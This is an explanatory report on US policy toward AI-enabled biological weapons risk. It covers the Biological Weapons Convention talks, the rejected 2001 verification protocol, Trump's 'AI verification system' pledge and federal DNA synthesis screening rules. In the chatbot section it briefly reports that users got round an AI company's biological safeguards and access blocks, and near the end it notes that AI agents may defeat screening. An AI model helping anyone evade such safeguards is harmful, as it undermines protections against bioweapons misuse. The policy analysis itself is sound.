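# The US government's position on AI-enabled biological risk, in the Biological Weapons Convention and at home

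## What the Biological Weapons Convention covers and where AI comes in

AI-enabled biological risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence helps a state, group or individual make a biological weapon, which is a germ or toxin spread on purpose to cause illness or death. The US government deals with this risk through domestic policy and the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. The treaty's members have been negotiating in Geneva since 2023 over ways to strengthen it. As of 6 December 2026, the negotiators had one session left, due to open the next day. At home, Presidents Biden and Trump have issued orders and policies on AI models, laboratory research and the sale of synthetic DNA.

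The Convention has 15 articles. It entered into force in 1975 and has 189 members, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned only the use of biological weapons. The Convention outlawed making and keeping them, and was the first multilateral treaty to do this for a whole class of weapons of mass destruction.

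### A ban that turns on purpose

Under Article I, the core of the ban, each member undertakes never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, according to the treaty text reprinted by the National Academies Press. A second clause extends the ban to weapons and equipment for delivering them.

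Specialists call the principle behind this wording the general purpose criterion. The Convention prohibits biological agents and toxins unless the holder has a permitted purpose, such as medicine or protection against disease, and keeps only the types and quantities that fit that purpose. For example, doctors inject tiny doses of botulinum toxin to treat muscle spasms, so a clinic's supply is lawful. A stockpile far beyond any medical need would violate the Convention.

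Because the ban depends on purpose, the Convention needs no list of forbidden germs, and a pathogen that nobody has yet seen is covered as soon as someone develops it for hostile ends. Richard Guthrie writes in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, that this criterion keeps the ban relevant whatever science produces next. The members have said much the same at their Review Conferences, where they take their main decisions about every five years. A United Nations conference document (2011) records their statement that the ban in Article I applies to every advance in the life sciences, and in any other science relevant to the treaty. Another declaration, in FAS's *Final Document*, extends the ban to agents "naturally or artificially created or altered", and to their components.

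The Convention covers AI-designed pathogens, so a state that used AI to develop one as a weapon would breach Article I, just as it would if its scientists had worked without AI. A model that designs proteins can help to find medicines, and the Convention does not forbid a state to own one. Legality depends on what the state intends to do with the model, which outsiders have great difficulty determining.

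### No inspectors, a small secretariat and no majority votes

The Convention has no formal verification system, meaning no agreed way to check whether members keep to the ban. A member that suspects a violation can consult the others under Article V or ask the UN Security Council to investigate under Article VI. In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) dismissed the consultations as having "no teeth" and noted that nobody had used the Security Council route. Members also submit yearly declarations about relevant laboratories and activities, known as confidence-building measures, but Pearson and colleagues found these "patchy and variable" where states made them at all.

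The treaty also has no large organisation to support it. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, an Implementation Support Unit inside the UN's disarmament office in Geneva gives administrative help with meetings and the exchange of declarations. When members set out to strengthen the Convention in 2022, they gave the unit only one extra full-time post, lasting until 2027.

Members take decisions by consensus, so a proposal passes only if none of them objects. This can make agreement hard to reach. At the ninth Review Conference, in 2022, delegates from 137 countries spent three weeks in Geneva, and on the last day they failed to agree on a declaration reviewing how the Convention was working. They did adopt a programme of future work, which the United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) records.

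The most important gap for AI is that the Convention binds states and does not act directly on a company that trains an AI model, a firm that sells DNA or a student with a laptop. It applies to them only through Article IV, which requires each member to take whatever national measures are necessary to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory. The article leaves the choice of measures to governments, and Pearson and colleagues pointed out that it does not even expressly require a criminal law.

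Guthrie, in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), credits the Convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many had feared, while granting that people often call it weak because it lacks institutions and verification. The treaty's effect is hard to prove because no one can observe the past half-century without it. Still, the ban has held as a norm while the means of breaking it have become much more common.

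### The verification protocol that the United States rejected

The members once came close to filling the largest of these gaps. From 1995 they negotiated a legally binding add-on treaty, called a protocol, and by spring 2001 the Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had proposed a compromise text. It would have required members to declare their most relevant sites. Inspectors from a new international organisation would have visited some of these at random and made other visits to clear up doubts about a declaration. They could also have investigated a facility or a suspicious outbreak of disease if one member accused another of a breach.

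On 25 July 2001 the chief US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". The reasoning in his speech, published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), bears on any later proposal for verification.

Mahley's main argument was that biology has too many possible weapons sites for regular inspection. The negotiators had modelled the protocol on the treaty on chemical weapons. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, so a government can list the plants and inspectors can visit them regularly. But almost any biological facility of some size could turn to weapons work. Mahley put the relevant sites in the United States alone in the thousands, if not tens of thousands, and their number and location kept changing. The protocol would therefore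 have covered a nearly arbitrary selection of sites, and inspectors would have visited a random sample of that selection, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating. Mahley called this "twice-removed randomness" and thought it would not deter cheating. US officials had also considered the most intrusive visits physically possible and concluded that even these would not yield complete or accurate information.

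Against this small benefit Mahley set several costs:

- The United States had the most extensive biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and declarations could expose its secrets.
- Inspectors might work out a company's trade secrets from things as ordinary as the capacity of a plant or the layout of its production line.
- Some delegations wanted members of the protocol to dissolve their separate export-control arrangements. Washington valued these, above all the Australia Group, in which a number of countries coordinate controls on goods useful for chemical and biological weapons.

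The main reply to Mahley was that he had judged the protocol by the wrong standard. In *Allergic Reaction*, published shortly before the speech but after Washington's conclusions were known, Rosenberg argued that the protocol was designed to raise or settle suspicions, so that intelligence agencies would know where to look, rather than to catch every cheat. Rosenberg borrowed an example from Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director for intelligence. A government with a secret weapons programme would ideally hide it inside a commercial plant. If it had to declare the plant and might receive visitors there, it would have to move the work to a clandestine site, which is riskier and harder to supply. Mahley had made a similar point to Congress in September 2000, saying that the United States had never thought the protocol would make the Convention verifiable by American standards, but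 had sought more transparency, which could complicate cheating.

Rosenberg also accused the United States of weakening the text it then called too weak. According to Rosenberg, US negotiators had insisted on loopholes for biodefence sites, had opposed declarations of production plants other than those making vaccines, and were responsible for the rule against taking samples during visits. In response to concerns about trade secrets, Pearson and colleagues wrote that the compulsory declarations required no proprietary information and that American sites would have received at most seven visits a year.

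Neither side believed that the protocol would reliably expose a determined violator, but they disagreed about whether partial transparency was worth the drawbacks. Mahley's count of facilities is a very strong objection to a scheme that aims for a full inventory, and the spread of biotechnology since 2001 has presumably made it stronger. It is a weaker objection to a scheme meant only to make cheating more difficult, which was the aim Mahley had described to Congress ten months earlier.

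The talks collapsed after the speech. *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, by Whitehair and Brugger, cites an official close to the negotiations who described the United States as the only country that did not support the text. Delegates then could not agree even on a procedural report, because they disagreed about whether it should blame the United States. It is less clear whether the protocol would have passed without the US rejection. Rosenberg, who strongly favoured the protocol, listed China, Libya, Cuba, Iran and Pakistan as having significant objections, and any of them could have blocked it because adoption required consensus.

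That November, after letters containing anthrax had killed people in the United States, President George W. Bush offered alternatives, which *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002) reproduces. Bush proposed a UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks, but several of his other proposals were for each government to carry out at home. Governments would pass strict criminal laws, oversee the genetic engineering of pathogens, and ensure that dangerous organisms were handled and shipped responsibly.

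### The Working Group's mandate

More than twenty years passed before the members agreed to take up compliance and verification again in a body with a mandate to recommend measures. The 2022 Review Conference created the Working Group, open to all members, and asked it for specific and effective measures to strengthen the Convention, "including possible legally-binding measures". The mandate has seven topics:

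- international cooperation and assistance for peaceful uses of biology, which Article X promises
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance, response and preparedness if someone uses a biological weapon
- organisation, institutions and finance

AI falls under scientific and technological developments on the list, though the list does not name it. The conference wanted a permanent mechanism to review new science in that area and advise members on it. The Convention currently has no standing body to advise them on what a new kind of AI model means for the ban. The conference also asked for a mechanism to support cooperation and assistance under Article X, and members have negotiated the two together ever since. CBW Events reports that negotiators copy elements of one into the other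 because some delegates think both need equal prominence in the package. Many developing countries see access to biotechnology as a large part of the Convention's purpose, so progress on science advice depends partly on a deal about aid and trade.

The conference gave the Working Group fifteen days of meetings a year and urged it to finish before the end of 2025. The group missed that deadline, and its last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. It must adopt its report by consensus and send it to the tenth Review Conference, due in 2027, which would decide what to do with it. Delegates have been agreeing on the draft paragraph by paragraph, but only provisionally. CBW Events explains that if the whole text fails, no delegation has to stand by the paragraphs it provisionally accepted. The United States raised its own objections in these sessions, including to wording on legally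 binding verification.

### Chatbots and biological design tools

People who worry about AI and biological weapons often have one of two quite different technologies in mind.

The fear about general-purpose chatbots, which work in ordinary language, is that one could guide a user through work that would otherwise take training, by explaining methods, answering questions and helping when something goes wrong. Researchers call the added ability "uplift". With chatbots, the concern is mainly about people who have the intent but lack the skill. AI companies build safeguards into their models to refuse such help, but these do not always work. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that some users had got round its biological safeguards, including measures that block access from certain parts of the world. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity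 Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, adds that these users were working scientists and that Anthropic did not accuse them of meaning harm. The episode is good evidence that people can evade safeguards, though it does not measure how much closer a chatbot would bring anyone to a weapon.

Biological design tools are AI models, trained on biological data, that predict or design proteins, genomes and other biological molecules. They are most useful to people who already know the field. The worry is that new designs might be more dangerous than what is found in nature, or harder to recognise. According to the Congressional Research Service, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, has warned that AI could design dangerous DNA sequences that current screening tools would miss. In August 2026 the Working Group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico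 Meyer, opened a session by pointing to recent reports on the use of AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

An AI-generated design is only a prediction until someone makes the molecule and tests it, and the briefing for Congress stresses that many such designs may not work at all. The difficulty of laboratory work limits the risk somewhat, but AI may also make that work easier.

### Why DNA orders are a point of control

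The step from file to physical material is also where a government can most easily add a check. Scientists who want a particular stretch of DNA commonly order it from a company, which makes and ships it. In synthesis screening, the company compares the order with known dangerous sequences, then checks that the customer is legitimate. A group of manufacturers, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, already has a common protocol for both checks.

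Screening DNA orders has practical advantages over controlling AI models. There are many models, and a developer can't recall one after releasing it for download, whereas DNA suppliers are businesses with addresses and customer records. Suppliers can also screen an order without knowing whether the buyer got the sequence from a chatbot, a design tool or a textbook. Screening places a fairly small burden on honest customers, since most orders have nothing to do with dangerous organisms.

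Software that screens DNA orders for resemblance to known threats may pass a new design that does the same harm with a different sequence, so checking the customer matters as much as checking the DNA. A benchtop synthesizer lets buyers make DNA in their own laboratory without ordering it from a supplier, so any control has to apply to the sale of the machine or be built into it. Screening orders also does not stop someone who obtains a natural pathogen from a laboratory collection.

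Some suppliers do not screen their orders. In 2026 a group of scientists, AI companies and biotechnology firms, including some members of the consortium, asked Congress to make screening mandatory for orders of DNA and of the equipment. The White House issued a narrower policy in November, tied to federal research money. Neither the proposed law nor the policy would bind a foreign supplier with no US customers. Under Article IV, that supplier's government decides whether the supplier has to screen.

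## What the United States has said and done in Geneva, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2024, the United States gave the Convention's members detailed ideas for investigations and for a new international organisation, but its main papers to the Working Group contained nothing about AI. In September 2025, President Trump promised an AI system to verify the treaty, but US officials came to the December meetings in Geneva without a written plan for it.

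### A friendlier position at the 2022 Review Conference

The United States went into the conference hoping to repair the damage to its reputation from rejecting the verification protocol in 2001. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in the *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the U.S. Approach* (2021) that the United States was determined to "strengthen and revitalize" the Convention. Late that year Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, proposed a working group to examine compliance. *BWC Review Conference Dispatch* (Mackby and Katakam, 2023) describes this as a process that could lead to discussions of verification.

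Members submitted 65 working papers to the conference, which UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Ninth Review Conference* (2022) lists by title. The United States submitted three of them alone:

- BWC/CONF.IX/WP.24, a report on its cooperation with other members under Article X
- BWC/CONF.IX/WP.25, on whether the confidence-building measures needed another look after 30 years
- BWC/CONF.IX/WP.30, on reinforcing the core ban in Article I

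The United States also submitted papers with other governments on laboratory safety and security (WP.29), standards for managing biological risks (WP.36) and foreign assistance (WP.51). None of the six papers has AI, verification or science advice in its title. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the third day of the conference, so most diplomats had probably not thought much about chatbots yet.

The United States set out its new position on verification in its national statement on 29 November. Richard Guthrie, who was in the hall, reported in BWPP's *The second day* (2022) that the United States had used the term "verification measures" positively for the first time in many Review Conferences. The US speaker also wanted a better understanding of what judging compliance would require. Several Western governments that had kept quiet on the subject because they expected American opposition now called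 for formal compliance measures. This suggests that the US position since 2001 had also held back its allies.

As a second concession, according to Mackby and Katakam, the United States accepted a body for international cooperation, which it had previously opposed for fear that some countries would use it to attack export controls. "We were rolling out the red carpet at this conference," one US delegate told them. Iran, Cuba and others still repeated their old complaint that Western sanctions deny them vaccines and equipment. The United States and Ukraine rejected Russia's allegations about biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, but Russia wanted the final document to cover them. On the last day, the Russian delegate blamed an unnamed country for the failure to agree on a full review of the treaty. The US representative responded with an attack on President Putin's government, and the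 American delegation walked out.

A draft from the day before would have set up a scientific advisory body immediately, but the final document left it to the Working Group to recommend one. Iran had long opposed such a body, while countries from every regional group supported it.

### Investigations instead of routine inspections

The fullest account of the American position is *U.S. Approach to the Working Group*, a US working paper from December 2023 (BWC/WG/3/WP.9/Rev.1). It begins by separating verification from transparency. The paper defines verification measures as those that provide specific information for judging, with significant confidence, whether a country is complying. Transparency measures only reduce doubts and suspicions, and the paper places the yearly declarations in this category.

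The United States was fairly ambitious on transparency. It asked the group to consider making some or all of the declarations legally binding, because many members submit them only occasionally or never. The declarations cover laboratories with the highest level of containment, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks and plants that make human vaccines, among other things.

The United States ruled out routine inspections as a way to verify compliance. Like Donald Mahley in 2001, US officials argued that there were too many relevant sites, by their estimate tens of thousands worldwide. They also said that inspectors would have trouble telling peaceful work from hostile work, and that a government with a weapons programme could evade inspection by not declaring the site, which might be small and look unremarkable from outside.

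The United States proposed a "toolbox" for cases in which one member has specific concerns about another, backed by credible evidence. It would include rapid investigations of alleged biological attacks, possibly under legally binding rules, and a procedure for dealing with suspicious facilities, whose details US officials left for later. They also wanted to protect military and commercial secrets and deter abusive accusations.

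This approach avoids the problem of numbers, since vaccine plants don't have to be inspected unless someone suspects them. But it works only after someone has found evidence. Countries with large intelligence services can find it much more easily than others, which may be one reason other members keep asking for more regular checks.

The paper also fully supported a mechanism for reviewing new science, to be in place by 2025. A few days later the United States (2023) repeated that commitment in its national statement, BWC/MSP/2023/WP.6, and said that agreement in the Working Group could lead to "the possible negotiation of a supplementary agreement". This was a considerable change from 2001, although the word "possible" meant that nobody was committed to negotiating. Much of the rest of the statement was a response to Russia, which had asked the UN Security Council to investigate its claims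 about Ukraine and had received two of the nine votes it needed.

Neither document contains a word about AI, although President Biden had signed an executive order dealing with AI and biological risks that October.

A year later, the United States made a more concrete proposal in *Possible Structure/Functions of a BWC Implementation Organization* (2024, BWC/WG/5/WP.1/Rev.1). Ten countries co-sponsored the paper, including Germany, Australia and the United Kingdom. It outlined a permanent organisation with an annual conference of all members, a smaller elected council and a technical secretariat. The organisation would be much smaller than its chemical weapons counterpart, which has about 450 staff and a budget of about 83 million euros. Both the conference and the council could vote when members could not reach consensus.

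The secretariat's staff would also make "familiarization visits" to high-containment laboratories that governments own, run or mostly fund, and to the headquarters of declared biodefence programmes. The visits would consist of briefings and tours, arranged well in advance, with no access to secrets. They would be less intrusive than the visits in the 2001 protocol, which were also meant to resolve doubts about declarations. An investigation team would handle accusations, but the rules for entering a suspect facility were again left open.

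Voting was perhaps the boldest element, because it would have ended any single member's power to block decisions. AI was again absent, though the secretariat would have employed scientists to keep up with new technology, and they could presumably have covered AI. The paper is dated 11 December 2024, less than six weeks before President Trump took office.

### President Trump's "AI verification system"

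The new administration began with a conventional endorsement of the treaty. In *Commemorating The 50th Anniversary Of The Biological Weapons Convention*, Secretary of State Rubio (2025) wrote that the United States remained "firmly committed" to it. He called for national, bilateral and multilateral efforts against biological weapons but did not mention verification or AI.

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, Trump blamed "reckless experiments overseas" for the Covid pandemic and said that many countries were continuing dangerous research. He announced that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel,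 indeed* (2026), a critique by Jean Pascal Zanders, who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years. The White House published no accompanying plan.

American officials repeated the promise in October at the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. They recalled the president's speech in the general debate, and on 22 October the United States (2025) invited others to help develop "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcement, verification and implementation. Within a month, the proposal had changed from a single verification system to a set of tools with several purposes.

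The closest thing to an explanation came in Geneva on 15 December, at a lunchtime event beside the members' annual meeting. The flyer, the United States' *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first question for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, gave the main speech. Zanders reports that he named these uses of AI:

- improving the confidence-building declarations
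- helping governments to collect the information for the declarations and fill in the forms
- flagging research that might be a problem
- strengthening national capabilities, such as monitoring supply chains, detecting a biological incident early, and investigating it and tracing who was responsible
- better screening of DNA orders, to keep dangerous material from malicious buyers

Very little of this is verification as US officials had defined it two years earlier. The first two uses concern transparency. DNA screening is a domestic measure against criminals and terrorists, and would reveal little about a government that makes its own DNA for a secret programme. Flagging research could produce leads about a possible violation, and better methods of tracing an attack would help an investigation. But DiNanno presented tracing as a task for national authorities and did not describe any shared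 system for judging whether a country complies. He mentioned verification again in his last paragraph, calling for "new thinking" without connecting it with AI.

Officials from the Departments of War, Health and Human Services, and Energy then spoke about drug development, pandemic monitoring and other applications. Someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone would establish that AI verification worked and keep countries' confidence in it. According to Zanders, the panel avoided the question.

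### How experts took the pledge

Zanders had expected a serious initiative to come with a concept note or working paper. The December session was an obvious occasion for one, since the Working Group's draft report proposed a new group on compliance and verification, but the United States submitted nothing. Zanders concluded that Trump had no concrete system in mind. He based this partly on Trump's delivery, including that the president improvised about AI but not about the treaty, which is weak evidence about a government's plans. The missing paper is much better evidence, especially since the United States had submitted detailed papers in each of the two previous Decembers.

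In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Lucas Fluegel (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued that experts were focusing too much on details. Fluegel conceded that AI could not close the verification gap alone, but noted that an American president had spoken in favour of verification after decades of tepid statements, and that Russia had called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel wanted diplomats to offer Trump something he might like, such as supplying American AI tools to poorer members to use in biomedical research and in preparing their declarations. This would also meet some of the demand for cooperation under Article X.

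The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, was also encouraging. It had already recommended using AI to look for signs of illicit weapons work and was planning a pilot project. It added that technology would help only as part of a broader strategy that included better declarations, international assessments of compliance, a stronger secretariat and a regular review of new science.

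Fluegel's claim was about politics and Zanders's was mainly about substance, so their views are easier to reconcile than they appear. In his article of 4 December, before the side event, Fluegel already warned that the opportunity was fading for lack of American action. DiNanno's presence in Geneva somewhat supports Fluegel's view. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) treats it as a sign of high-level political attention, and Zanders could remember only three comparable visits in his 29 years.

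There is little sign of follow-up in 2026. CBW Events' daily reports from the February and August sessions record American positions on half a dozen matters, but none on an AI verification system. On 24 September 2026, a year after the speech, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* described a "leadership vacuum" on AI advances, especially on bioweapons.

An AI system would also have to overcome the objections that American officials raised to inspections in 2023. Software that searches publications and trade data might well identify places to examine more closely. It would be much harder for it to find a small undeclared laboratory that leaves no public trace, or to infer a researcher's intentions from equipment that works equally well for making vaccines and weapons.

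### American objections in the 2026 sessions

When the Working Group turned to the wording of its final report, the United States objected on several points, including some on which it had earlier taken a different view.

CBW Events reports that in February the United States proposed limiting the planned group on compliance and verification to Articles I and II. Article I contains the ban itself, and Article II requires members to destroy existing weapons or divert them to peaceful use. Many delegations resisted. Some wanted to include Article X, so that a refusal to export biotechnology could become a question of compliance, which Washington would understandably oppose. Others pointed out that the treaty has prohibitions outside the first two articles, such as Article III, which forbids members to pass biological weapons to anyone else. The American wording would therefore have excluded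 that prohibition as well as the trade dispute.

The chair's draft repeated the 2022 phrase "possible legally-binding measures". In August the United States raised questions about such language in the text on verification. Its own 2023 paper had used almost the same phrase and suggested legally binding declarations.

**The Tianjin guidelines** are model codes of conduct for scientists, developed by Chinese and American institutions with an international network of science academies. Mackby and Katakam describe them as a Chinese initiative that had US support in 2022. In August 2026, according to CBW Events, the United States proposed deleting the sentence that referred to them. China had wanted members to "endorse" the guidelines and would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge", while Iran preferred "take note".

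The draft would create a voluntary fund for international cooperation. The United States objected to letting the fund accept money from donors that are not members of the Convention, such as the European Union. Everyone else who spoke about this in that meeting wanted a wider pool of donors. The Netherlands had warned that it was unlikely to contribute separately if the EU could not pay in. According to CBW Events, the US position appeared to be a change in national policy, and the reasons for it were unclear.

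Many delegations wanted the members of the proposed science body to be fairly balanced by region and gender. In February, the United States wanted to delete every reference to this balance. In August, it alone refused to settle the disputed wording. By contrast, its 2024 proposal had called for an "equitable geographic distribution" of laboratory visits, and Jenkins had hosted an event on diversity at the 2022 conference.

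The objection about donors may matter most for AI, although it isn't about technology. Members treat the cooperation and science mechanisms as a pair, so a dispute over who may fund the cooperation mechanism can also delay the science mechanism, which would advise them on new AI models.

### Iran, Russia and the delay

Other countries seem to be responsible for most of the delay. When the December 2025 session closed, just before the group's deadline, members had agreed on only about half of the draft. In CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), Guthrie singled out Iran for repeatedly proposing changes that no other delegation had supported in earlier discussions. Three days after the session closed, Russia's procedural objections reduced the annual meeting of members to a single day. Russia had raised the same objections, about how observers may take part, in the two previous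 years, and those meetings had dealt with little beyond formalities.

In February 2026, after three years of talks, the Russian delegation called the negotiation a "first reading" of the text, and the chair firmly rejected the description. Before the August session, CBW Events named Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions. Iranian and Russian ministers had met the week before and promised to cooperate more closely, including on the Convention.

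Other disputes are older, and no single country is responsible for them. Exporting countries want to keep control over what they sell abroad, while importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals. Members also disagree about how far the new bodies should have to decide by consensus and whether the members' annual meeting may take substantive decisions.

The United States has therefore been one obstacle among several. It raised most of its recorded objections after the original deadline had passed, but was willing to settle some of them. In August, negotiators used the language of Article I to agree on almost all of the disputed list of topics for future verification talks. At lunchtime on the day they discussed confidence-building measures, Iran and the United States both asked for more time, and that afternoon both accepted a revised paragraph.

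The share of agreed text rose from about 60 to 75 per cent during the February session and reached 93.5 per cent by the end of August. These figures include paragraphs that delegates had accepted only in informal talks, and some delegations had already withdrawn their agreement to such paragraphs by the time the August session opened.

The negotiators have five working days, from 7 to 11 December, to settle the issues still open, including the role of consensus, the powers of the annual meeting, part of the text on sanctions and the question of outside donors. Guthrie's August reports also record no agreement on whether verification measures could be legally binding. The chair has suggested letting the 2027 Review Conference put parts of the package into effect at once, since members might otherwise have to wait for the next one in 2032.

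Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Guthrie doubts that many members would pay for another four years of talks. Some delegates have begun to wonder whether another forum would be better, and Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol as the obvious choice. The Protocol could cover science advice and the investigation of alleged attacks, which was the first item in the American toolbox of 2023. It has no equivalent of Article X, so developing countries would lose their main bargaining point.

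## What Washington has required at home, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 President Biden required AI developers to report to the government on their most powerful models, with a special rule for models trained on biological data. President Trump ended that requirement on his first day back in office. Since then, the most detailed federal requirements have been about synthetic DNA. They apply to scientists who take federal research money and to the companies that supply them. According to the Congressional Research Service, no overarching federal statute on biosafety and biosecurity carries enforceable penalties, apart from a programme that covers certain listed germs and toxins.

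### Biden's reporting rule for AI models

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", roughly meaning powerful models that could also threaten national security. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the finished model and how they protected it from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on testing, these results had to include any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

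A company had to report a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23, a thousand times less, if the training data was primarily biological sequences. Officials presumably set the lower threshold because specialised biology models need much less computing than chatbots. The order also required owners of large computing clusters to report them. The smallest cluster that qualified could in theory perform 10^23 operations in about 17 minutes and 10^26 in more than 11 days. Both training thresholds were provisional, and the Commerce Department was supposed to replace them with better criteria.

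Computing power is easy to measure but a crude guide to danger. A model trained mostly on ordinary text, but also on a good deal of biology, was subject to the higher threshold, and a small model trained on particularly dangerous data could fall below both thresholds. The reporting rule also did not stop a company from releasing a model that had done badly in its tests.

Biden ordered several studies as well:

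- The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how AI could be misused to make biological and other weapons of mass destruction. It also had to recommend ways of regulating the training, release and use of risky models.
- The Pentagon had to commission a study from the National Academies on how AI increases biosecurity risks. The study would cover models trained on biological data and the government's own datasets on pathogens.
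- The Department of Energy had 270 days to develop tools for testing whether AI models could produce outputs that amount to biological threats, among other dangers.

The order also dealt with DNA suppliers, on the grounds that AI could substantially increase the misuse of synthetic DNA. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had 180 days to write a framework for synthesis screening. Agencies that fund life-sciences research then had another 180 days to make it a condition of their grants.

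### The framework that outlived the order

OSTP (2024) released the framework on 29 April 2024. It was only a recommendation to companies that make DNA, but federally funded scientists would have to buy from companies that followed it. Those companies had to check every customer's identity, and to look into the customer's legitimacy if an order contained a "sequence of concern", meaning DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. According to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, they had to look for such sequences in every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the single letters of DNA or RNA.

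A supplier qualified by signing an annual statement that it complied. This took little time or money, but a scientist had to take the supplier's word that its screening worked. In September 2024, OSTP gave researchers and their institutions a grace period until April 2025.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, according to the White House's notice to Congress (*House Document 119-28*, 2025). This removed the basis for the reports on AI models and the order's instructions to federal agencies. The framework was a separate document, so it remained in place.

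On 5 May 2025, only weeks after the grace period ended, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, reproduced in the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). The order gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework and called for a "commonsense approach". ASPR, the federal health preparedness office, then put a notice about the coming replacement above its description of the funding requirement in *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

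The May order also required OSTP to replace a 2024 policy on dangerous-pathogen research that was due to take effect the next day. Universities had already prepared for the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

### The AI Action Plan and a missed deadline

The 90 days ran out in early August 2025. In late July the White House had published America's AI Action Plan, a list of recommended policies with a short section on biosecurity. It recommended that every institution with federal research funding use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers, and that the government enforce this instead of relying on suppliers' own statements. OSTP would also bring companies together to work out how to share data about possibly fraudulent or malicious customers, who can otherwise try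 another company when one turns them away.

The plan recommended that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluate the most advanced AI systems for national security risks, including help with biological weapons. It imposed no obligations until agencies acted on it. It did not mention the Convention, but it called for the United States to work with "allies and partners" to get screening adopted abroad.

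OSTP missed its deadline by 15 months. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the direction of screening policy after the May order as uncertain. Companies could keep following the 2024 framework, but they knew the government intended to change it.

Some former officials also worried that too few people were left to do the work. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, summarising a Washington Post article of August 2026, gives their account. By the end of Biden's term, a biological security team of about 30 people coordinated agencies and advised senior officials. The new administration cut the team, and at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity. The administration also closed the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy,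 which Biden's AI order had named as a recipient of several reports on biological risk. The office reopened in spring 2026, after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

A White House official replied that the administration's commitment to addressing AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing". The official said that Biden's measures were too limited, that the administration wanted to strengthen them, and that it had been developing policy for more than a year. The official did not answer the questions about staff. The account of the cuts comes from three former officials and does not show that the cuts caused the delay. The new screening policy appeared less than three months later and was stricter than the old one in most respects.

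### How NSTM-6 works

The White House issued NSTM-6 on 5 November 2026. Suppose that a university laboratory with a federal grant wants to order a gene. Once the policy is fully in force, the process should go like this:

1. The laboratory chooses a company from a public list of "Adherent Suppliers". According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will keep this list in coordination with the agriculture department. The laboratory may not buy synthetic DNA or RNA, or a benchtop synthesizer, from anyone else.
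2. The supplier verifies the customer.
3. If the order has 50 or more nucleotides, the supplier submits it to a screener that NIST has verified. NIST maintains the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them.
4. If the screener flags the order, its operator reports this directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier reports any concern that it cannot resolve.
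5. The supplier keeps the screening records and its correspondence with the customer for at least eight years.

The main improvement on the 2024 framework is outside verification. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that NIST will also attack the screening systems to find out what gets through. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science* magazine's coverage.

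The 50-nucleotide limit is more controversial. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who welcomed the policy, pointed out that an attacker could order many shorter pieces from different companies and join them together. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to secure the DNA supply, has a similar concern. Its staff's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) calls NSTM-6 a big step but says that new ways of assembling genomes from short fragments have made gene-length screening insufficient by itself. It adds that AI agents may be able to defeat many current screening methods unless companies patch them. These people have spent years promoting screening, so their doubts deserve some weight.

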